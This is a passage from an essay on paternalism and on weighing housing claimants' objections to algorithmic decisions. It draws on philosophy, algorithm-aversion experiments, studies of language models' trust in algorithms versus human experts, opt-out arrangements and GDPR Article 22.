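It is less clear whether an aggregator can be paternalistic just by giving a preference less weight. Suppose the town surveys its claimants and then reduces some of their numbers before adding them up. No claimant was entitled to settle the matter alone, so the town hasn't obviously interfered with her liberty. (Throwing out her ballot in a referendum would be different, because she has a right to have it counted.)

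Some definitions are broader. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism to include interfering with someone's decision-making for her own good, and acting for her good against her preferences or with indifference to them. Coercion isn't essential. In Michal Sládeček's example, a parent who wants a child to eat healthy food could force the child, offer rewards or get rid of the junk food. Any of these would be paternalistic if it rested on doubts about the child's ability to decide.

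By that test, the town's reason for reducing a claimant's number matters. If it removes her fear of errors because it has already counted the real errors, it makes no judgement about her ability to run her life. The same is true if it leaves out her views about other people's claims. But suppose fifty-five claimants object on principle, by 6 units each, and an official decides that being heard can't be worth more than 2 units to anyone. The total rises from −30 to 300 − 110 = 190. The town now counts each objector as gaining 1 unit from a system that, by her own account, would leave her 3 units worse off. The official has replaced her view of her own good with his, and the town will act on his view. That is paternalistic in spirit, even though nobody forced the claimants to do anything when they filled in the survey.

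### Treating people as unable to run their own affairs

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong would object to the official's low opinion of the claimants' judgement. He argues that paternalism is presumptively wrong because it treats adults as unable to pursue their own interests effectively, and so diminishes their status as free and equal citizens. He allows that the benefits may sometimes outweigh this wrong.

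Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, objects when people substitute their own judgement for someone else's because they think it better, on matters properly within that person's control. On her account this can be paternalistic even when the aim is to benefit third parties. If the official had valued being heard at 5 units, the total would have been 25, and each objector would have been 2 units worse off even on his figures. He could no longer claim to be acting for their own good, but Shiffrin could still object to how he arrived at the 5.

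One reply is that an aggregator has to interpret what people tell it. A 6 on a survey might stand for expected errors, distress, a wish to be heard or irritation with the council. Taking it at face value is also an interpretation, and a bad one for the forty claimants with a false belief. If a friend wants the train to Leeds and runs for the wrong platform, we don't respect her by letting her carry on.

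Correcting someone doesn't imply that she is incapable. Everyone makes mistakes like this, and someone who uses an ability badly on one occasion still has it. People's equal status as citizens can't depend on their being equally good at estimating error rates. It is also hard to see why acting on evidence of a mistake should be wrong just because the evidence reflects badly on the person who made it.

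This reply deals with Ruth and the forty claimants, but it doesn't help the official who capped the value of being heard, because he can't point to any mistake. Accurate corrections can also damage people's standing. If the council announces that it adjusted claimants' answers because the claimants misunderstood the figures, some residents will conclude that people who need housing can't think for themselves. The council could limit the damage by checking everyone's beliefs in the same way, including those of officials who support the algorithm.

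The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes judging interference by whether we would all agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motivation. Most people would probably agree in advance to let an institution correct their false beliefs about error rates before acting on their answers, but far fewer would let an official decide how much they should care about being heard.

### Whether each person is the best judge

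The obvious objection to the official is that each person is the best judge of her own interests. Goodin distinguishes four versions of this principle and accepts only the weakest.

The boldest version makes the claimant the only judge of her own interests, because nobody else has access to her mind. Goodin answers that when people say something is in their interests, they are giving others a reason to help. Others must be able to understand that reason, which means they can also assess it. If a claimant explains why she wants a hearing, the town can assess her reason, but it has to do so and can't just lower her number.

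On another version, others may judge a person's interests better than she does, but should leave her alone because only she will suffer if she is wrong. This is roughly true of Nadia, but a mistake about a whole town's housing system affects everyone who uses it. Goodin does accept that some things benefit people only if they see them as benefits. His example is John Locke's argument against compulsory worship, that worship without sincere belief saves nobody. A fair hearing may be partly like this. If a claimant doesn't feel that a text box on a form amounts to a hearing, telling her that it does won't give her what she is missing.

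Another version of the argument is that a person should judge her own interests because the responsibility is hers. Goodin replies that this would at most justify *letting* people judge for themselves, not making them do so, and he cites evidence that many people prefer to avoid responsibility.

That leaves the empirical claim that people usually judge their own interests better than anyone else does. Goodin thinks it fails predictably when people have weak wills, have to deal with probabilities, or face consequences far in the future. Comparing error rates means dealing with probabilities, so the claim gives little reason to defer to people's false beliefs about accuracy. The wish to be heard doesn't obviously involve any of these weaknesses.

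In those cases, Goodin trusts officials to judge better because they have no personal stake and answer to voters. Neither safeguard is reliable in the town. The housing department may want to save money, and the officers may want to keep their jobs. Most voters will never claim housing, and they may overestimate how willing claimants are to accept AI, as the non-claimants in Dong and colleagues' survey did.

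The economist Robert Sugden, who criticizes the idea of an inner rational agent, would let people have what they choose, even when they choose mistakenly. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he addresses his advice to the people who will live under an arrangement rather than to a planner who looks after them. He argues that it is in their interest to be able to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for, even if their wants are inconsistent. For example, a diner might take whichever comes first on the counter, the cake or the fruit. She may have no settled preference for a planner to discover, but she still benefits from a cafeteria that sells both.

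Fanciullo discusses Sugden's approach as an alternative to the two leading theories in welfare economics. One measures people's welfare by their actual choices, and the other by what they would choose if they were perfectly rational. Sugden instead asks what opportunities people have and leaves it to them to use them well or badly.

This is attractive in Nadia's case, especially if she pays any extra cost of the doctor's time. It is harder to accept for Ruth, who might die of a tumour that the algorithm would have found. Sugden's view does allow telling her the figures, so the disagreement is only about what to do if she doesn't believe them. His view is less helpful when a town has to choose one system for everybody. It favours letting each claimant choose who decides her claim. If that is impossible, some claimants won't get what they would have chosen, and his view doesn't determine whose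 preference should prevail.

### Informing, nudging and overriding

Telling Ruth the figures wouldn't normally count as paternalism. An earlier version (2002) of Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*, contrasts paternalism with giving people information, good arguments or incentives. Information also helps the hospital tell its two patients apart, since it would change Ruth's mind but not Nadia's.

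But patients have to trust whoever informs them, and several groups that may try to inform them have something to gain. Woods describes a video from a 2014 advertising campaign by an American nurses' union. In it, a robotic nurse called FRANK misdiagnoses a man, who loses a leg as a result, and then tells him he is pregnant. A hospital that has just bought an algorithm isn't neutral either. Figures from an independent body would be more convincing.

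Nudging goes further. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how choices are presented that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. The hospital could likewise use the algorithm for every patient who doesn't ask for a doctor. This would help someone like Ruth, who never got round to reading the leaflet. But such nudges are supposed to promote ends that people already have, so they can't be justified in the same way for Nadia, who has compared the options and chosen.

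Some nudges work by misleading people. Painting lane lines closer together at a sharp turn makes drivers think they are going faster than they are, so they slow down. The earlier version of Dworkin's entry describes manipulation, including deception, as interfering with how people reach decisions. A hospital would be manipulating its patients if it gave the algorithm a doctor's name and photograph, and the deception would work best on those who most wanted a person. Even if the default were honest and 90% of patients stayed with the algorithm, the hospital couldn't fairly cite this as proof of public acceptance, because many might not have noticed that they had a choice.

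The hospital has the best case for overriding Ruth when there is no time to explain, as in Mill's bridge example. If she arrived in an emergency and had told staff only that she wanted the best chance of survival, they could use the algorithm and explain later. The case is harder if the hospital explains the figures properly and she refuses to believe them, because her choice is then voluntary but still rests on a false belief. There is a good argument for letting her have the doctor anyway, since she bears most of the risk and hospitals are sometimes wrong about their own figures. In Tom's case, however, if the danger to others justifies the ban, it does so whether or not he believes the figures.

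### When a machine judges objections to machines

The town might also use an AI system to read claimants' answers, separate mistaken objections from principled ones and recommend how much each should count. The more the system discounted objections to automated decisions, the more decisions would go to systems like it.

This comes close to making the system a judge in its own cause. Unlike a human judge in that position, who has something to gain from the verdict, an AI system may have no interests of its own. But its training could still have biased it for or against algorithms, and the same bias would affect any check it made of its own work. Its developer might also profit if it recommended more automation. Claimants who object to a machine judging them would have to let a machine judge that objection. Courts do rule on their own jurisdiction, but a higher court can usually overrule them.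 The housing officers would be no more neutral, since their jobs depend on the answer.

There is evidence that language models have biases of this kind, and that their direction depends on how researchers test them. In mid-2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, for *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026). They asked each model to rate, from 1 to 100, how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease, driving a truck, hiring and firing employees, and recommending music. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

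The researchers then had the models bet $100 on either a human expert or an algorithm in six of the tasks. Before each bet, they showed the model ten past predictions from each, along with the correct answers. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the human was more accurate in half of the trials, so a model that always chose the better predictor would have bet on the algorithm half the time. Overall, the eight models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks with both predictors labelled as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the words "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the bias.

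In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The average difference in trust was now close to zero, and the only model with a clear difference, GPT-5, favoured the algorithm. All six rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would explain. They also bet on the better predictor much more often than the older models had. The percentages below, calculated from the published regressions, show how often a model would choose the better predictor in a typical task.

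| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

The small advantage that algorithms still had in 2026 falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

These experiments were about trust and accuracy, and nobody asked the models how much weight people's objections deserve. They do show that a model can favour one side without having anything to gain. Bo and colleagues caution that the preferences they measured are features of generated text and don't show that the models hold preferences. The results also suggest that the wording of the town's instructions could affect its total. When asked for its opinion, a 2024 model might have expressed sympathy for claimants' distrust, then picked the algorithm over a more accurate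 officer when shown both their track records. Because the ratings moved towards algorithms in about 18 months, the town would have to test each new model before relying on it.

The town could test the system by adapting the researchers' method of changing the labels. It would write pairs of invented objections, identical except that one claimant wanted an officer instead of an algorithm and the other wanted the reverse, and check whether the system gave both the same weight. Passing would show only that the system treated the two preferences alike, since it could still give too little weight to everyone's wish to choose who decides. People outside the housing department should therefore set the rules for what counts as a mistake, and a claimant whose objection the system classed as mistaken should be able to challenge that classification before a person.

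## Ways to give the objection weight

After the town has corrected every false belief it can find, twenty claimants still want an officer to decide their claims and know what they would be giving up. So far they have lost because the algorithm's benefits to everyone outweigh their objection. The town could measure that objection more carefully, give claimants some influence over what the algorithm decides, let them opt out, or guarantee everyone a human decision regardless of how the benefits and objections add up.

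### How much better would it have to be?

The loss of 6 units per objector is an invented figure. To estimate the real one, the town could ask each claimant how many more claims per hundred the algorithm would have to get right than the officers do before she accepted it. This number is her switching point. Suppose the algorithm actually gets 10 more right, and this accounts for its 3 units of benefit. Each extra correct decision per hundred is then worth 0.3 units to a claimant. If her switching point is 20, she must lose 20 × 0.3 = 6 units by having a machine decide.

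Schaap and colleagues studied a similar trade-off in three experiments. (They report 841 participants in total, although the samples they describe add up to 631.) They varied the benefits offered by the algorithm and the human expert, and who had the final say. In the first investment experiment, the returns were 21% and 3%. Raising the algorithm's return moved the average answer 2.4 points towards it on a seven-point scale, while giving participants the final say over its choices moved the answer only 0.5 points. In the second experiment, participants had a real pound to invest, and control made no detectable difference.

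Control mattered more in dating. In the third experiment, the algorithm or the expert chose a partner for a date with 75% or 95% accuracy. Higher accuracy moved the average answer 1.3 points towards the algorithm, and having the final say moved it 1.7 points. Participants also slightly preferred a human matchmaker, averaging 3.5 on a scale where 4 was neutral.

If every percentage point of benefit counts equally, these averages imply that the final say was worth about 4 to 6 percentage points of return to the investors and 26 to 28 points of accuracy to the daters. On the same assumption, about 8 extra points of accuracy would have made up for the matchmaker being a machine. These estimates are very rough, because the researchers tested only two levels of each benefit. A 21% return is also seven times a 3% return, and almost anything else would look unimportant beside a difference that large.

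Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes a larger survey by the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch, which dates from the Biden presidency. About 4,000 people each imagined a decision about whether they would win a coffee shop gift card, get a bank loan, join a promising clinical trial or have to pay a traffic fine. The survey randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm to decide, told them how the two compared in areas such as cost, speed and accuracy, and let them switch. Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm. When it cost less or paid more, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when the two were equal. When one decider made many errors and the other few, 74% picked the more accurate one. The stakes also mattered, since 56% wanted a human to decide the fine and about the same share wanted the algorithm for the gift card.

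People tended to stay with whatever the survey had first given them. Of those who started with the algorithm, 62% kept it, and 58% of those who started with a human kept the human. This makes a switching point harder to interpret. A claimant who has always had an officer may demand a big improvement before she switches to the algorithm, but if she had started with the algorithm, she might not have asked for an officer.

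*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), a registered trial that is under way or recently finished, measures switching points directly. It surveys about 1,500 American adults about either autonomous weapons or AI judges, with or without a human who can override each decision. Participants first say whether they would accept the AI if it did no better than people. The survey then offers improvements of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% in performance, equal treatment and cost separately, and continues to 100% for those who keep refusing. Anyone who refuses every improvement on every measure is a "never-switcher". The registry entry, last updated in May 2026, contains no results.

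People give up nothing by answering this way, so an objector who knows that the town will use her number has a reason to exaggerate it. To check for this, Chan and Kurtis have set aside $100 for an organisation that opposes AI in the participant's area, and one randomly chosen participant can change the amount. Leaving it unchanged earns that participant 75 cents, and doubling it earns nothing. Someone who doubles it therefore gives up a little money to oppose AI.

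Never-switchers are a harder problem for the town. If five of the twenty objectors would refuse any improvement and the other fifteen lose 6 units each, the fifteen lose 90 units in total. The five would then have to lose more than 300 − 90 = 210 units, or 42 each, to tip the balance. A loss of 42 units corresponds to 140 extra correct decisions in every hundred, which is impossible, so no answer about accuracy could show whether an objection was that large. The town itself would have to choose a figure for the five, or protect them in a way that doesn't depend on the total.

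Other people's interests can still outweigh an objection after it has been measured. The objectors lose out if the algorithm is chosen, and everyone who would have gained from it loses out if the officers are chosen instead.

### A small say in the result

Giving people slight control over an algorithm makes them much more willing to use it. In experiments Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2018, participants earned money by predicting how well high-school students had done on a maths test. They could use a model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first experiment, with 288 participants, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule half of the forecasts, 73% did.

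A second experiment varied how much they could change:

| Largest adjustment to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Participants who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used it. In a third experiment, being able to adjust the model also made people more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to use it again.

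*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with 280 participants who predicted how many bicycles people would hire. Of those who could adjust the model's predictions, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't. The researchers also showed some participants charts of how the model worked, but this made little difference (63.9% chose it with the charts and 60.2% without). The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the charts. Still, people seem to care more about being able to change an answer than about seeing how the model reached it.

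Adjustments can also make an algorithm's answers worse. Bohlen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Sele and Chugunova whose title reports that putting a human in the loop increases uptake but decreases accuracy. This is compatible with the improvement in the 2018 experiments, because an adjustable model attracts people who would otherwise have relied on their own worse guesses, although people who would have used the model anyway may make some of its forecasts worse. If the town made its algorithm compulsory, adjustments couldn't improve accuracy by attracting more users. The town would have to justify them by the errors they corrected or by how they helped the objectors.

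The participants were also making forecasts about other people. The town can't let claimants adjust their own scores, because everyone would add the full amount and the ranking would stay the same. Instead, an officer would have to make the changes after hearing from each claimant.

Suppose that claimants with a score of 60 or more get a flat, and that an officer may move a claimant's score by 2 points after meeting her. A claimant on 59 could get a flat as a result of the meeting. A claimant on 45 will be refused however sympathetic the officer is, so the meeting is worth something to her only if she values being heard for its own sake.

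It is therefore unclear whether slight control resolves the objection or only reassures people. People who wanted to influence the result should have cared whether they could change a forecast by 10 percentiles or by 2, yet the size of the limit made no clear difference. A token amount of control may have been enough to make them comfortable, or they may have wanted to take part in the decision, which even a small adjustment let them do. On average, those who chose the model used only half to two-thirds of the adjustment they were allowed, so most of them don't seem to have felt constrained.

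The town could find out by telling claimants that the meeting with the officer changes one decision in fifty. If they still valued the meeting, it would have given them something they wanted. If they had valued it only because they thought the officer could do much more, the town would have calmed them by misleading them.

Even a real hearing can reduce accuracy. If it cut each objector's loss from 6 units to 3, but the officers' changes reduced every claimant's benefit from accuracy by 0.3 units, the total would be (100 × 2.7) − (20 × 3) = 210. That is better than the 180 from compulsory use without a hearing, but the eighty claimants who never asked for a hearing would bear most of the lost accuracy.

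### Letting people opt out

The town could instead keep some officers for the twenty claimants who want them. Those claimants would be back at 0 rather than −3, and the other eighty would still gain 3 units each.

| Arrangement | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm for everyone | 180 | 2,600 if the town counts objections as they fade, 1,800 if it counts them at full strength |
| Officers for the twenty, algorithm for the rest | 80 × 3 = 240 | 2,400 |

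These totals leave out the cost of the officers. Over one year, the opt-out is better if keeping them costs less than 60 units. Over ten years, the answer depends on how the town should count objections that fade. If it counts them as they fade, compulsory use is 200 units ahead even if the officers cost nothing. If it counts them at their original strength, the opt-out is 600 units ahead before the cost of the officers, so it is better if they cost less than 60 units a year.

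The ten-year figure for the opt-out assumes that nobody changes their mind. If ten of the twenty moved to the algorithm after two years and no longer minded it, each would gain 3 units a year for the remaining eight. The extra 240 units would bring the total to 2,640, slightly more than compulsory use achieves under either way of counting. But each person who still uses the officers adds only 3 units to the total, so a service with fixed costs would become harder to justify as people left it.

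An opt-out is open to people who are mistaken as well as to those who object on principle. If the forty claimants with the false belief about errors also asked for officers, only forty people would use the algorithm and the total would be 120, well below the 180 from compulsory use. To reach 180, the town would have to persuade at least twenty of them to use the algorithm. The Brookings survey is somewhat encouraging, since 72% of people who started with a human who made many errors switched when they could use an algorithm that made few. If the forty responded in the same way, about 29 would choose the algorithm and the total would be 207. That is only 27 units a year more than compulsory use to set against the expense of officers.

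The town would also have to decide who gets an officer without asking. It could avoid setting a default by using what Brookings calls a forced choice, in which nobody starts with either option. A cheap way to do this would be a form that makes every claimant tick one of two boxes, with both error rates shown beside them.

Some claimants might choose an officer because they hope he will favour them over others who need a flat. The town could reduce this problem by having a second officer check a sample of the decisions.

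Opting out doesn't help a claimant who objects to a machine judging anyone, because her neighbours' claims would still go to the algorithm. The town may have good reason not to count her wish about their claims, though, because it is an external preference, meaning a preference about how other people are treated. Opting out also fails where people can't choose separately. Pedestrians, for example, can't opt out of meeting human drivers.

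If the town pays the officers from the housing budget, claimants who are happy with the algorithm help to pay for those who aren't. A fee would put the cost on the objectors, but it would tend to select those who could afford it, not those who minded most. Making people wait longer for an officer would have the same fault, because a claimant sleeping in her car can hardly wait six months, even if one staying with her parents could.

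### A right that the total can't outweigh

A legal right protects an objector regardless of how strongly she objects or how many people agree with her. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision to refuse someone a home would almost certainly qualify.

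The right has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

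The second exception matters most to the town, because a national law that authorised automated housing decisions with suitable safeguards would let the town make its algorithm compulsory for everyone. A right of this kind therefore stops a housing department, but not a parliament, from overriding the twenty because the total favours it.

The word "solely" is another weakness. A council might argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because an officer approves every decision, even if she approves whatever the algorithm recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this evasion harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But an officer who reads the file and then nearly always agrees with the algorithm is harder to classify, and her involvement might give claimants little of what they wanted from a human.

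In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argues that the change would weaken the test of whether automation is necessary for a contract. A company could then justify an automated decision because it had designed its service that way, even if a person could have made the decision. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), which campaigns against much of the package, but her concern is reasonable because almost any company can design a service that needs automation.

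The change may not happen. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop it. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own. Talks on a final text can't begin until Parliament does, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

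Britain has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on significant automated decisions with rules that permit most of them if people get certain safeguards. An organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and still provide human intervention if they ask. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, and these could cover a housing claim that mentions an illness.

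Human review on request is enough for someone who wants mistakes corrected, provided the reviewer is willing to disagree with the algorithm. It gives less to someone who wanted a person to decide in the first place. She has to go through the machine's decision, find out that she can challenge it, and then ask for a review, and people in a housing crisis may not manage all of that.

Legislators can also protect people from particular kinds of automated decision instead of all significant ones. California's law of September 2026, for example, concerns dismissals decided by AI alone. Narrow laws like this let legislators require human involvement where they think the objection is most reasonable, without requiring it of every organisation that sorts applications by computer.

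That cost can be high, because a right holds even when hardly anyone uses it. Suppose only one claimant still wanted a human officer, and keeping him cost 20 units a year. She would gain only 3 units, so closing his desk would leave the group better off overall. A right to a human decision would keep it open, at a cost of about 0.2 units to each of the other ninety-nine. Many people would probably accept that when someone's home is at stake, but not for a coffee shop gift card. Reserving whole occupations for humans would cost the public far more, and would also protect the current holders of those jobs, who tend to be better paid than average.
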